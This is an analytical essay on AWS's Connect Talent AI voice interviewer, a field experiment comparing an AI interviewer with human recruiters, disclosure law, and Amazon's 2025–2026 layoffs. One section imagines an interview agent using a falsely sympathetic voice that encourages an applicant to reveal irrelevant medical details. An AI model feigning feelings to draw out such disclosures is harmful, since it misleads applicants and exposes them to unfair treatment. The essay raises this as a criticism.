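Timing matters at least as much as tone. Older voice bots ran separate programs in sequence to turn speech into text, write a reply and read it aloud, and each step added to the delay. *Amazon Nova Sonic* (Scott, 2025) describes the result as a "polite but hollow three-second gap". On the phone, an applicant can't tell such a gap from a dropped line, and may start talking again just as the reply arrives.

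Judging when the other person has finished speaking is harder. AWS's *Agentic voice best practices*, a guide for Connect Customer, explains one method. The speech recogniser keeps estimating how likely the caller is to have finished, and ends the caller's turn when the estimate reaches 0.7. It also ends the turn after 640 milliseconds of silence, whatever the estimate. Companies can raise these settings to 0.9 and ten seconds.

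Suppose an applicant to the shoe chain says "I rang the other branches", then pauses for a second to remember what happened next. With the default settings, the agent would start talking after less than two-thirds of a second, and the transcript might miss the best part of the answer. For callers reading out an account number, AWS recommends a threshold of 0.9 and two to four seconds of silence. An applicant trying to recall a difficult customer needs at least as long.

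The disadvantage is that the agent also replies more slowly to people who have finished speaking. This is Horvitz's trade-off about when to interrupt, but in an interview an extra second of silence is only slightly awkward, while a lost answer could keep someone from getting the job.

Callers also need to be able to interrupt the agent, for example to correct a misunderstanding. Connect Customer allows this by default. The guide suggests switching interruptions off for legal notices that people must hear in full.

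The voice engine infers a suitable emotion from the text, and designers can add instructions for speed, volume, emotion or a laugh. The emotion controls are still in beta and work best when the emotion matches the text. Follow-up questions depend on the language model, so a beautiful voice won't help if the agent asks applicants whether they have ever dealt with an angry customer just after they have described one.

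### Whether Connect Talent uses Nova Sonic

According to AWS's *Configure Amazon Nova Sonic Speech-to-Speech*, Amazon's speech model Nova Sonic converts a customer's speech directly into a spoken reply, while Connect still controls the steps of the call. The model can therefore respond to how people say something as well as to their words. In *Amazon Connect introduces agentic self-service with more natural, expressive, and adaptive voice* (2025), AWS claims that agents using Nova Sonic match their voice to the customer's tone and sentiment.

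A company using Connect Customer has to select Nova Sonic if it wants to use it, along with a compatible voice such as Matthew or Olivia. The default is now a system called agentic voice, which has a separate recogniser and voice engine. ETCentric's *Amazon Adds Agentic AI to 'Connect' Customer Service Tool* reports that Connect also works with speech products from two other suppliers, Deepgram and ElevenLabs. Knowing that a company uses Connect is therefore not enough to tell which model is speaking.

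AWS does not say in its documentation that Connect Talent uses Nova Sonic. In the product's FAQs, it says only that Connect Talent uses conversation technology "similar" to Connect Customer's. Some circumstantial evidence suggests that it does use Nova Sonic. Connect Talent runs in the same two US regions where AWS first offered Nova Sonic in Connect, and in November 2025 Nova Sonic in Connect supported all of Connect Talent's six languages except Portuguese. AWS may have added Portuguese since, or Connect Talent may use something else.

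AWS has not said whether the audio affects applicants' scores. This matters to them because a model that adapts to their tone must first process it.

### A field experiment with real applicants

The best evidence on AI-led voice interviews comes from *Voice AI in Firms* (Jabarian and Henkel, 2025), an experiment with a recruitment firm in the Philippines. The firm, PSG Global Solutions, hires customer service staff for large American and European companies. Between March and June 2025 it received 70,884 applications for entry-level jobs and found 67,056 of them eligible. It randomly assigned 40,103 of the eligible applicants to an AI interviewer called Anna, 13,557 to human recruiters, and 13,396 to a choice between the two.

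Anna and the recruiters followed the same guide, which covered up to 14 topics and allowed follow-up questions. A full interview lasted 10 to 20 minutes, about the same as in Connect Talent. Applicants then took a test of their language and analytical skills. A human recruiter reviewed each interview, including Anna's, along with the test results and decided whether to make an offer. Anna told applicants at the start that it was an AI and that a human would make the decision.

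| Outcome | Human interviewer | AI interviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Received an offer | 8.70% | 9.73% |
| Started the job | 5.63% | 6.62% |
| Started and still employed after a month | 4.62% | 5.42% |
| Still employed after a month, among those who started | 82% | 82% |

The first three rows are shares of all the applicants assigned to each interviewer. For every 1,000 applicants, the AI interviews led to about ten more offers, ten more people starting work and eight more still there a month later. These are relative gains of 12%, 18% and 17%.

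Employers gained on the last of these because more people got jobs and turned up for them, not because Anna found more loyal workers. The bottom row, calculated from the paper's counts, shows that people who started were equally likely to stay in the job, whichever group they were in. The gain is still valuable in an industry that is always short of staff.

The firm's recruiters did not expect this. When asked to predict the results, 61% thought the AI interviews would be of lower quality, and only 15% thought they would lead to more offers.

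The transcripts suggest why they were wrong. The median AI interview covered nine topics, compared with five for the median human one. Human recruiters more often ended an interview early because an applicant didn't meet a requirement, which explains part of the difference. Anna also followed the guide more consistently. But applicants asked Anna fewer questions, a disadvantage for them because an interview is also their chance to learn about the job.

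Another possible explanation is that recruiters were more generous to people they hadn't interviewed themselves. Among applicants who came to the firm's offices, recruiters scored the AI's interviews an average of 2.01 out of 3 and their own 1.90. However, if they had lowered their standards much, the extra hires would probably have left sooner. A later version of the paper, *Voice AI in Firms* (Jabarian and Henkel, 2026), also reports no decline in the productivity of the people hired.

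Recruiters gave less weight to the interview score and more to the language test when Anna conducted the interview. This was a sensible precaution with a new kind of evidence. Recruiters using Connect Talent would find it harder to do the same, because the product scores both the interview and the skills assessment.

### How far the results apply to AWS

The experiment supports using an AI to ask questions, but it doesn't test an AI that scores the answers, which Connect Talent also does. *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (2026), a review of AI recruitment systems, points out that human recruiters kept authority over evaluation and hiring.

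The type of job matters too. These applicants wanted to work in call centres, where most of the job is speaking clear English on the phone, so a phone interview was also a sample of their work. It would be a much poorer sample of warehouse work.

Jabarian and Henkel registered their plans in advance, and the firm had no role in the analysis. After the study, Jabarian accepted an unpaid advisory post as the firm's Chief AI Economist. That doesn't undermine the random assignment, but it is a good reason for researchers with no connection to the firm to replicate the study.

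The follow-up work doesn't independently confirm that an AI can hold a good conversation. The 2026 version reports the same experiment, and so does a second paper on applicants' choice of interviewer. *A Brave New World of Hiring* (Avery, Ip and colleagues, 2026) reports a separate field experiment on recorded answers and AI assessment, in which applicants submitted their answers to an online platform without talking to any interviewer.

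### What applicants thought of Anna

The firm also surveyed applicants, and 2,764 of the 19,200 it contacted completed the survey. They were about as likely to recommend the firm after an AI interview (8.97 out of 10 on average) as after a human one (8.84). Stress and comfort were also similar. The clearest complaint was that Anna felt significantly less natural.

Anna put people at ease about as well as a recruiter did without sounding as natural, which weakens the case for AWS's effort to make the voice more human. The paper's technical appendix says that Anna took between 0.4 and 1.8 seconds to respond and calls this "indistinguishable from human turn-taking". It also says that a delay of more than a second breaks the flow of a conversation. By that standard, some of Anna's replies were too slow, and applicants may well have noticed.

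Fewer people reported gender discrimination by the AI (3.3%) than by the human recruiters (6.0%). But only 14% of the people invited answered the survey, and few reported discrimination. An applicant may also find it harder to recognise discrimination by software than by a recruiter who makes a remark.

In 5% of the AI interviews, applicants ended the call because they didn't want to talk to a machine. Technical failures of the AI spoiled another 7%, so an employer might save more interviews by improving the system's reliability than by making it more pleasant to talk to.

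Of the applicants who could choose and did so, 78% picked the AI. Convenience probably explains much of this, since Anna could interview them immediately. The procedure may also have nudged them towards the AI, because continuing a call is easier than arranging another one. Anna phoned applicants who had not chosen within a certain time, explained the procedure and then asked which interviewer they wanted.

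The applicants who chose Anna had slightly lower test scores, averaging 3.14 out of 6 for language, compared with 3.37 for those who chose a human. Employers might therefore treat the choice as a sign of ability. Chicago Booth's *The Hidden Cost of Choice in AI Hiring* describes a model of this by Jabarian and Pëllumb Reshidi, based on the same experiment, in which weaker applicants do worse than they would if the employer assigned interviewers at random. An employer that offers a human alternative should therefore promise not to count the choice for or against anyone, and keep it out of the scores.

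### When a warmer voice helps, and when it misleads

Interviews make people nervous, and nervous people give short answers. A voice that responds promptly, waits through a pause and picks up on a detail may encourage them to say more, which also helps the employer. Anna's results are consistent with this argument. But every applicant in the AI group heard the announcement, and the experiment did not compare a more human voice with a less human one, so it can't show how much either the voice or the announcement changed people's trust or their answers.

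Fluent speech doesn't give software all of a person's influence. Jabarian and Henkel cite other research in which AI callers were less effective than humans at collecting debts. Perhaps people find it easier to break a promise to a machine.

The announcement may also affect what applicants say. *How AI Assessment Tools Affect Job Candidates' Behavior* (Goergen, De Bellis and Klesse, 2026) draws on research with more than 13,000 participants. People who believed that an algorithm was judging them emphasised their analytical strengths and played down qualities such as empathy and creativity. This could make it harder for a shop to find someone who is good with customers.

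A very human voice might reduce this effect, but partly by making applicants forget that a machine is scoring them. Telling them what the employer wants to know would be more honest. The agent could say, "This question is about how you treat customers," and applicants would have less reason to guess which answers an algorithm scores highly.

Anna may have avoided some of the problem by promising that a human would evaluate the interview. An employer using Connect Talent can't honestly make the same promise, because the AI scores the interview and recruiters may not open every file.

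The strongest objection to a warm voice is that it suggests someone is listening with sympathy. In one example from AWS's voice guide, the agent says "I understand this is frustrating" in a sympathetic tone. In another, it says it has heard a joke before, and laughs. This does little harm when a caller wants a refund for a late parcel, because the false sympathy won't affect whether they get it.

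A sympathetic, human-sounding voice could do damage in a job interview. Suppose an agent interviewing someone for a job selling shoes asks about a gap in their employment, and the applicant explains that they were looking after their dying father. The agent says in a softer voice that it is sorry. Encouraged, the applicant mentions the depression that followed. The recording and transcript, which a recruiter can open, now contain medical information that is irrelevant to the job.

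Some human interviewers who heard the same story would use it unfairly, but a considerate one would steer the applicant back to the job and leave the illness out of the notes. *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* warns that a fluent conversation can still go beyond what the applicant consented to, or favor a communication style unrelated to job performance. A natural voice makes both problems harder to notice because the interview seems to be going well.

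AWS's agent can avoid sounding cold without implying that it has feelings. It can be patient, allow interruptions and ask relevant follow-up questions, which are also the natural behaviors that help applicants most. When someone brings up an illness, the agent could say, "You don't need to give any medical details," and return to the question. That would be more considerate than a sympathetic tone, and it fits Ouilhet Olmos's claim that software can copy good working habits without pretending to be a person.

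### What employers have to tell applicants

Laws in several places already require some disclosure. The EU's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, requires providers to design systems that interact with people so that those people know they are dealing with an AI, unless this is obvious. The Act set 2 August 2026 as the starting date. It also requires employers to tell applicants when hiring software, which it classes as high-risk, helps to make decisions about them. That duty was originally due to start on the same date, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the high-risk rules. In New York City, Local Law 144 requires advance notice to candidates and an annual independent bias audit for automated hiring tools, according to Reworked's *AI interview agents redefine the job application*. Illinois has required employers to notify applicants about the use of AI in hiring since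 1 January 2026.

A notice can satisfy a disclosure rule while doing little to inform the applicant. Someone may click past a paragraph on a careers page two weeks before the interview and remember none of it when a friendly voice asks the first question. A notice can also disclose that the interviewer is a machine but leave out the scoring, which matters more to the result.

AWS leaves most of the disclosure to the employer. Its *Electronic communication notice and consent terms*, which also apply to Connect Talent, require customers to tell people that the system may record, transcribe or process their communications. The Connect Talent section of the service terms requires employers to set up the applicant's experience lawfully, but it has no separate clause requiring them to say that the interviewer is an AI. Aubrey's assurance that applicants will know they are talking to an AI therefore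 depends on the employer's settings, or on a default that AWS has not described publicly.

A useful announcement would briefly tell applicants that an AI is asking the questions and scoring the answers, whether a person will read the interview before any rejection, and how to ask for a different kind of interview. Employers also have a practical reason to offer human review. *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* cites two studies in which applicants reacted better to an organisation when a human manager reviewed an AI-based rejection.

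Connect Customer already has the controls for a clear announcement. AWS suggests slowing the voice to 80% of its normal speed for important or legal information, and an employer could turn interruptions off during the announcement and back on as soon as the interview begins.

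## How humorphism was linked to Amazon's job cuts

Amazon introduced humorphism exactly three months after it confirmed the second half of the largest job cuts in its history. Bensinger opened the Reuters report on the launch by describing Connect Talent as a way to speed up hiring by "excising a sizable chunk of the human element", meaning the face-to-face interview. Later, after explaining that Aubrey sees humorphism as an attempt to humanize AI, Bensinger mentioned fears of job losses and added that Amazon had linked some of its roughly 30,000 corporate job cuts since October to efficiencies gained through AI.

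Bensinger didn't claim that humorphism caused any of the cuts, or that Connect's agents took over anyone's job. The connection between the word and the cuts appears to come from this one article. Allwork.Space (2026), a site about workplaces, ran the same passage, so it isn't an independent source.

Casey Newton raised the same cuts in a June 2026 Platformer interview with AWS chief executive Matt Garman, but did not discuss humorphism. Newton was interested in the product, and in an executive "talking up the value of labor" while selling software that might displace workers. That criticism would apply even if AWS had never named its design philosophy, whereas Bensinger's comparison depends on the wording, particularly the verb "humanize".

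### The cuts from October 2025 to December 2026

The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) reported that Amazon had about 350,000 corporate employees when the cuts began, out of a total workforce of about 1.56 million. The October 2025 round cut 4% of the corporate jobs, and the two large rounds together cut just under 9%.

| Date | Corporate jobs cut | Parts of Amazon affected |
|---|---|---|
| 28 October 2025 | About 14,000 | Across the company |
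| 28 January 2026 | About 16,000 | AWS, retail, Prime Video and human resources, among others |
| July 2026 | Not disclosed | The artificial general intelligence unit |
| Early October 2026 | Fewer than 1,000 | Mainly the stores division |
| Late October 2026 | About 250 | Devices and services |
| 1 December 2026 | Fewer than 1,000 | Books, Kindle, Amazon Business and human resources |

*Amazon Confirms AGI Layoffs Ahead Of Q2 Earnings Report* (Millward, 2026) reported that the July round cut jobs among the people who build Amazon's large AI models. The early October cuts affected workers in the United States, India and the United Kingdom, according to *Amazon to cut nearly 1,000 white-collar jobs across stores division* (Sinkewicz, 2026). Human Resources Director (2026) gave the figures for late October and December in *Amazon job cuts hit HR, books and Kindle units in latest layoffs*. The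 December cuts came in the middle of re:Invent, where AWS was promoting its agents.

In January, Amazon's head of human resources, Beth Galetti, told staff that the company did not plan to announce broad reductions every few months. The later rounds are consistent with that, since those with known figures total fewer than 2,250 jobs. But after three rounds in about eight weeks, employees in the stores division may still feel that cuts are happening regularly.

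The way Amazon told employees about the cuts made the word "humanize" less convincing. In October 2025, employees learned from emails to their personal addresses that they were "no longer required to perform work on Amazon's behalf", The Philadelphia Inquirer reported. *What Amazon’s Leaked Layoff Email Reveals About CX Priorities* (Fisher, 2026) reports that some employees found out by accident in January, when a message about the cuts went out a day early with a calendar invitation titled "Send project Dawn email".

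Colleen Aubrey, the executive behind the most quoted definition of humorphism, had written that layoff email three months earlier. One didn't cause the other, and senior executives at any large company may have to write both. But Aubrey knew about the cuts when she told Reuters that AWS was trying to humanize AI, and could have expected the comparison.

### The effect on human resources teams

Connect Talent does work that recruiters do, so cuts to Amazon's HR staff look like the most direct evidence that AI is replacing them. In October 2025, SHRM, a professional association for HR staff, relayed a Fortune report that Amazon was preparing to cut up to 15% of its HR division. The division had more than 10,000 employees, so the plan would have affected around 1,500 people, though they included technology staff as well as recruiters. Amazon had not confirmed the plan. Amazon then cut HR jobs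 in January 2026 and again in December.

However, Amazon was cutting HR jobs well before it sold an AI interviewer. When Jassy, the company's chief executive, announced just over 18,000 job cuts in early 2023, most of them were in the stores division and HR. Later that year he announced about 9,000 more and again named HR among the main units affected. That round included recruiters at AWS, according to People Matters' *AWS job cuts*.

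A simple explanation that doesn't involve AI is that a company planning to hire fewer people needs fewer recruiters. Finding out whether AI also played a part would require knowing how many people each Amazon recruiter hired before and after the cuts. If Amazon had a third fewer recruiters but was hiring as many people as before, either software was doing some of the work or the remaining recruiters were working much harder.

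The case is a little stronger for customer service. *Amazon confirms job cuts impacting hundreds of employees in retail unit* (Bishop, 2026) lists customer service among the teams that lost jobs in October 2026, and Amazon had already rebuilt its customer service chatbot with generative AI by June 2025. Automation could therefore plausibly have contributed to those cuts, but Amazon has not said so, and the overlap between the chatbot's work and the job cuts is weak evidence on its own.

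### What Amazon has said about the cause

Before the cuts, in a June 2025 memo to employees, Jassy predicted that Amazon would need fewer people for some jobs and more for others. He said it was hard to know how this would balance out over time, but he expected efficiency gains from AI to "reduce our total corporate workforce" within the next few years.

The same memo describes AI agents as "teammates that we can call on at various stages of our work". Ten months before the launch, Jassy was already using humorphism's central metaphor alongside a forecast of job losses, and he evidently saw no conflict between them. He expected agents to take over routine tasks and make the remaining jobs "more exciting and fun". Soon afterwards, he told Jim Cramer on CNBC that automation would leave fewer people in some jobs and make others more interesting, Fortune (2025) reported.

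Galetti explained the first large round of cuts, on 28 October 2025, in a memo to staff that Amazon published. The company wanted less bureaucracy and fewer layers of management, and it was moving resources to its "biggest bets". Galetti also anticipated the question of why a successful company was cutting jobs, and answered that AI was helping companies innovate much faster, so Amazon had to be "organized more leanly". Galetti did not write that AI had taken over the work of the people who were leaving.

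Two days later, an analyst asked Jassy about headcount on an earnings call. He replied that the cuts were "not really financially driven" and "not even really AI-driven, not right now, at least", as quoted in Axios' *Amazon CEO says layoffs aren't about AI* (2025). He said the reason was culture, because Amazon had grown so fast for several years that it had ended up with too many people and layers.

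In a January 2026 memo, also published by Amazon (2026), Galetti again gave layers, ownership and bureaucracy as the reasons, and explained that some teams had not finished their reorganisation in October. The memo does not mention AI. For the December round, a spokesperson said only that the new structure would help Amazon "deliver on our priorities". Amazon has not said that AI directly caused those cuts, as EconoTimes' *Amazon Confirms Corporate Job Cuts During AWS re:Invent* (2026) points out.

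Fisher writes that Jassy's explanation "shifted over time" and that he walked back the link to AI. That fairly describes the change in emphasis. On a Tuesday, employees read that AI was a reason for a leaner company, and on the Thursday investors heard that AI wasn't really the reason. But both statements can be true, because a company may remove layers of management when it expects AI to speed up its competitors, before any AI has replaced anyone. Jassy's "not right now" is also consistent with his June forecast.

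Bensinger wrote that Amazon had tied some of the cuts to efficiencies gained through AI, but neither layoff memo goes that far. Jassy's forecast, made before the cuts, comes closest. Amazon may have made the connection elsewhere, but Bensinger's report does not quote it doing so.

Outside observers have offered other causes. The Philadelphia Inquirer mentioned overhiring during the pandemic, which fits Jassy's account of growing too fast. Gartner's *AI-Driven, Talent-Focused* (2025) interpreted the October cuts as a "talent remix", in which a company moves resources to its priorities, and noted that most layoffs in 2025 were unrelated to AI. Fortune (2025) discussed the 14,000 cuts alongside Amazon's growing spending on AI.

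That last comparison suggests that AI could lead to job losses without doing anyone's work, if companies cut salaries to pay for data centres. But this can only partly explain Amazon's cuts. Assuming each corporate job costs Amazon $250,000 a year, cutting 30,000 of them saves $7.5 billion a year. Newton put Amazon's planned capital spending for 2026 at about $200 billion, so the savings would cover less than 4% of it. An executive who has to defend spending on that scale may still want to show restraint elsewhere.

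If the main aim was to remove layers of management, as Jassy said, managers should make up an unusually large share of the people who left, and the remaining managers should have more direct reports. However, Fisher noted in January that Amazon had not disclosed exactly which positions it was eliminating.

### The argument against "humanized" AI

Neither Bensinger nor Newton sets out a formal argument, but their points combine into one that many readers will have in mind:

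1. AWS sells agents that do work people now do, such as interviewing job applicants.
2. When software does part of the work, an employer needs fewer people to get the same amount done.
3. Employers will use this to cut jobs, as Amazon's own chief executive expects to do.
4. Therefore "humanize" and "teammate" make the products sound better for workers than they are.

Few people would dispute the first premise, and the second is arithmetic. The shoe chain's recruiters would spend about 83 hours reading the transcripts, instead of 250 hours holding the interviews. The third premise is less certain, because an employer can also use the saved hours to do more work.

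The conclusion depends on what people take the words to mean. Aubrey uses "humanize" to describe how the software behaves, and an agent can be considerate towards the one recruiter left in an office that used to have three. Saying that software "adapts to how humans work" doesn't promise that the same number of people will be working. But "teammate" normally means someone who joins a team, and people don't expect a new teammate to shrink it. In both layoff memos, Galetti used "teammates" for the employees who were about to lose their jobs, and Jassy had used the same word for AI agents in June, so AWS has little reason to complain if people make the connection.

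There is no evidence that humorphism caused any of the job cuts. Amazon had announced all 30,000 before it launched Connect Talent as a preview or used the word "humorphism" in public. Most of what an agent is supposed to do under humorphism, such as wait for a good moment to interrupt, has no obvious effect on staffing either.

A humorphic product can suit its users very well and still reduce how many of them a company needs. Connect Decisions has the humorphic habit of retaining what it learns from planners after they leave, which helps the remaining staff but also makes the company less dependent on experienced planners. Aubrey's comparison of the user to a manager who delegates to agents also suggests that a company could need fewer people, since one manager can direct many agents.

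### Garman's reply

Newton told Garman that Connect Talent sounded "pretty close to automating a full job". Garman answered that Amazon had been automating work for about 25 years so that its employees could do something more valuable. He said recruiters would rather look for talented people and guide candidates through the process than enter their details or email them interview times. He agreed that this "absolutely is automating away jobs", and said there would be new things to do in their place.

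Garman's examples are clerical, but Connect Talent also conducts the interviews and scores the answers. Few recruiters would miss sending reminder emails. Talking to applicants and judging their answers is much closer to why people become recruiters, and it is also how they find the talent Garman wants them to look for.

His reply still works for some employers. The shoe chain saves about 167 recruiter hours. If it spent them all on its 50 new sales assistants, each would get more than three hours of personal attention. A company hiring engineers might well pay for that, because losing a good candidate is expensive. A shoe chain hiring for December probably would not, and AWS built Connect Talent for this kind of high-volume hiring.

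Many employers, though, never had time to interview most of their applicants. If the shoe chain used to skim 1,000 applications and telephone 60 people, those calls took only 15 hours. Most of the agent's interviews would then be additional ones, and a recruiter who read every transcript would have more work than before. The effect on jobs therefore depends largely on what the employer did previously. Victor Soroka, who runs a recruitment firm, ignored this when he told SHRM that one recruiter with AI can do what used to take five. He gave no data, and the claim can't hold for an employer that had only one recruiter.

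Newton then asked how many professions have related work that people can move into. Spreadsheets reportedly eliminated about 400,000 jobs for bookkeeping clerks but created 600,000 for accountants, because cheaper calculation increased the demand for analysis. Typists, by contrast, had to find a different kind of work when word processors arrived. Garman said he didn't know the answer, but that he saw more hiring whenever he looked into it. For example, he said companies were hiring software developers in record numbers.

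What happens to developers is a poor guide to what will happen to recruiters. When software becomes cheaper to write, companies want more of it, so they may employ more people to direct the work. Cheaper interviews don't create more vacancies. An employer may interview more people for each vacancy, which gives recruiters more to read, but the number it hires depends mainly on how much work there is in its shops and warehouses. Recruiting jobs therefore seem more likely to decline with automation, as typing jobs did, than to grow, as accounting jobs did.

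Nichol Bradford, who works on AI at SHRM, offers a better defence of Garman's view. She expects software to take over many of HR specialists' tasks and leave more generalists, who would have time for coaching and career development. HR staff have long said that day-to-day tasks crowd these out. This work is probably worth doing, but employers have put it off for years, which suggests that they don't value it highly. Some will prefer to save the salaries.

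Garman also pointed out that Amazon was hiring 11,000 interns and new graduates in 2026. This is good evidence that he believes what he says about junior employees. The hiring doesn't offset the cuts, because interns are temporary and jobs for new graduates don't help the recruiters who were laid off. Amazon offered most of the affected employees 90 days to look for another role inside the company. The share who found one would be the best available test of Garman's promise to "find other things for those folks to do", but Galetti's memos came too early to include it.

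Galetti (2026) later made a claim much like Garman's. In August 2026, she wrote in *I'm an Amazon SVP who hadn't coded in 25 years* that AI tools were expanding what people can do and "not replacing it". More than 1,500 people in her HR organisation had entered a competition to build something useful with AI. One entrant replaced a manual process that took nearly four hours with an automatic check that takes a second, saving tens of thousands of hours a year.

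That employee became more capable. But even 20,000 hours is about a year's work for ten full-time employees, and Galetti doesn't say what the people who used to run the process do now. They may be doing better work. HR was among the units that lost jobs three months later. Nothing connects those cuts to this app, but the example shows how a tool can make one person more capable and also remove the need for someone else's time.

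### DeMaio's reply

Pasquale DeMaio, who runs Connect Talent, presents it as support for recruiters, not a replacement, because the AI hands over to a person after the interview. But the handover requires only one recruiter, and the shoe chain, not AWS, decides whether to employ two or ten. Even if DeMaio sincerely intends the product to help recruiters, a customer can buy it to employ fewer of them. AWS could make his claim easier to believe by publishing how many recruiters its early customers had before adopting Connect Talent and a year afterwards.

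This also matters to customers, because humorphic products depend on their users to correct drafts, explain decisions and pass on what they know. A planner who suspects that the company will use these explanations to replace planners has good reason to share as little as possible. An employer could reduce that fear by putting in writing, before it switches the agents on, what its staff will do with the hours they save.
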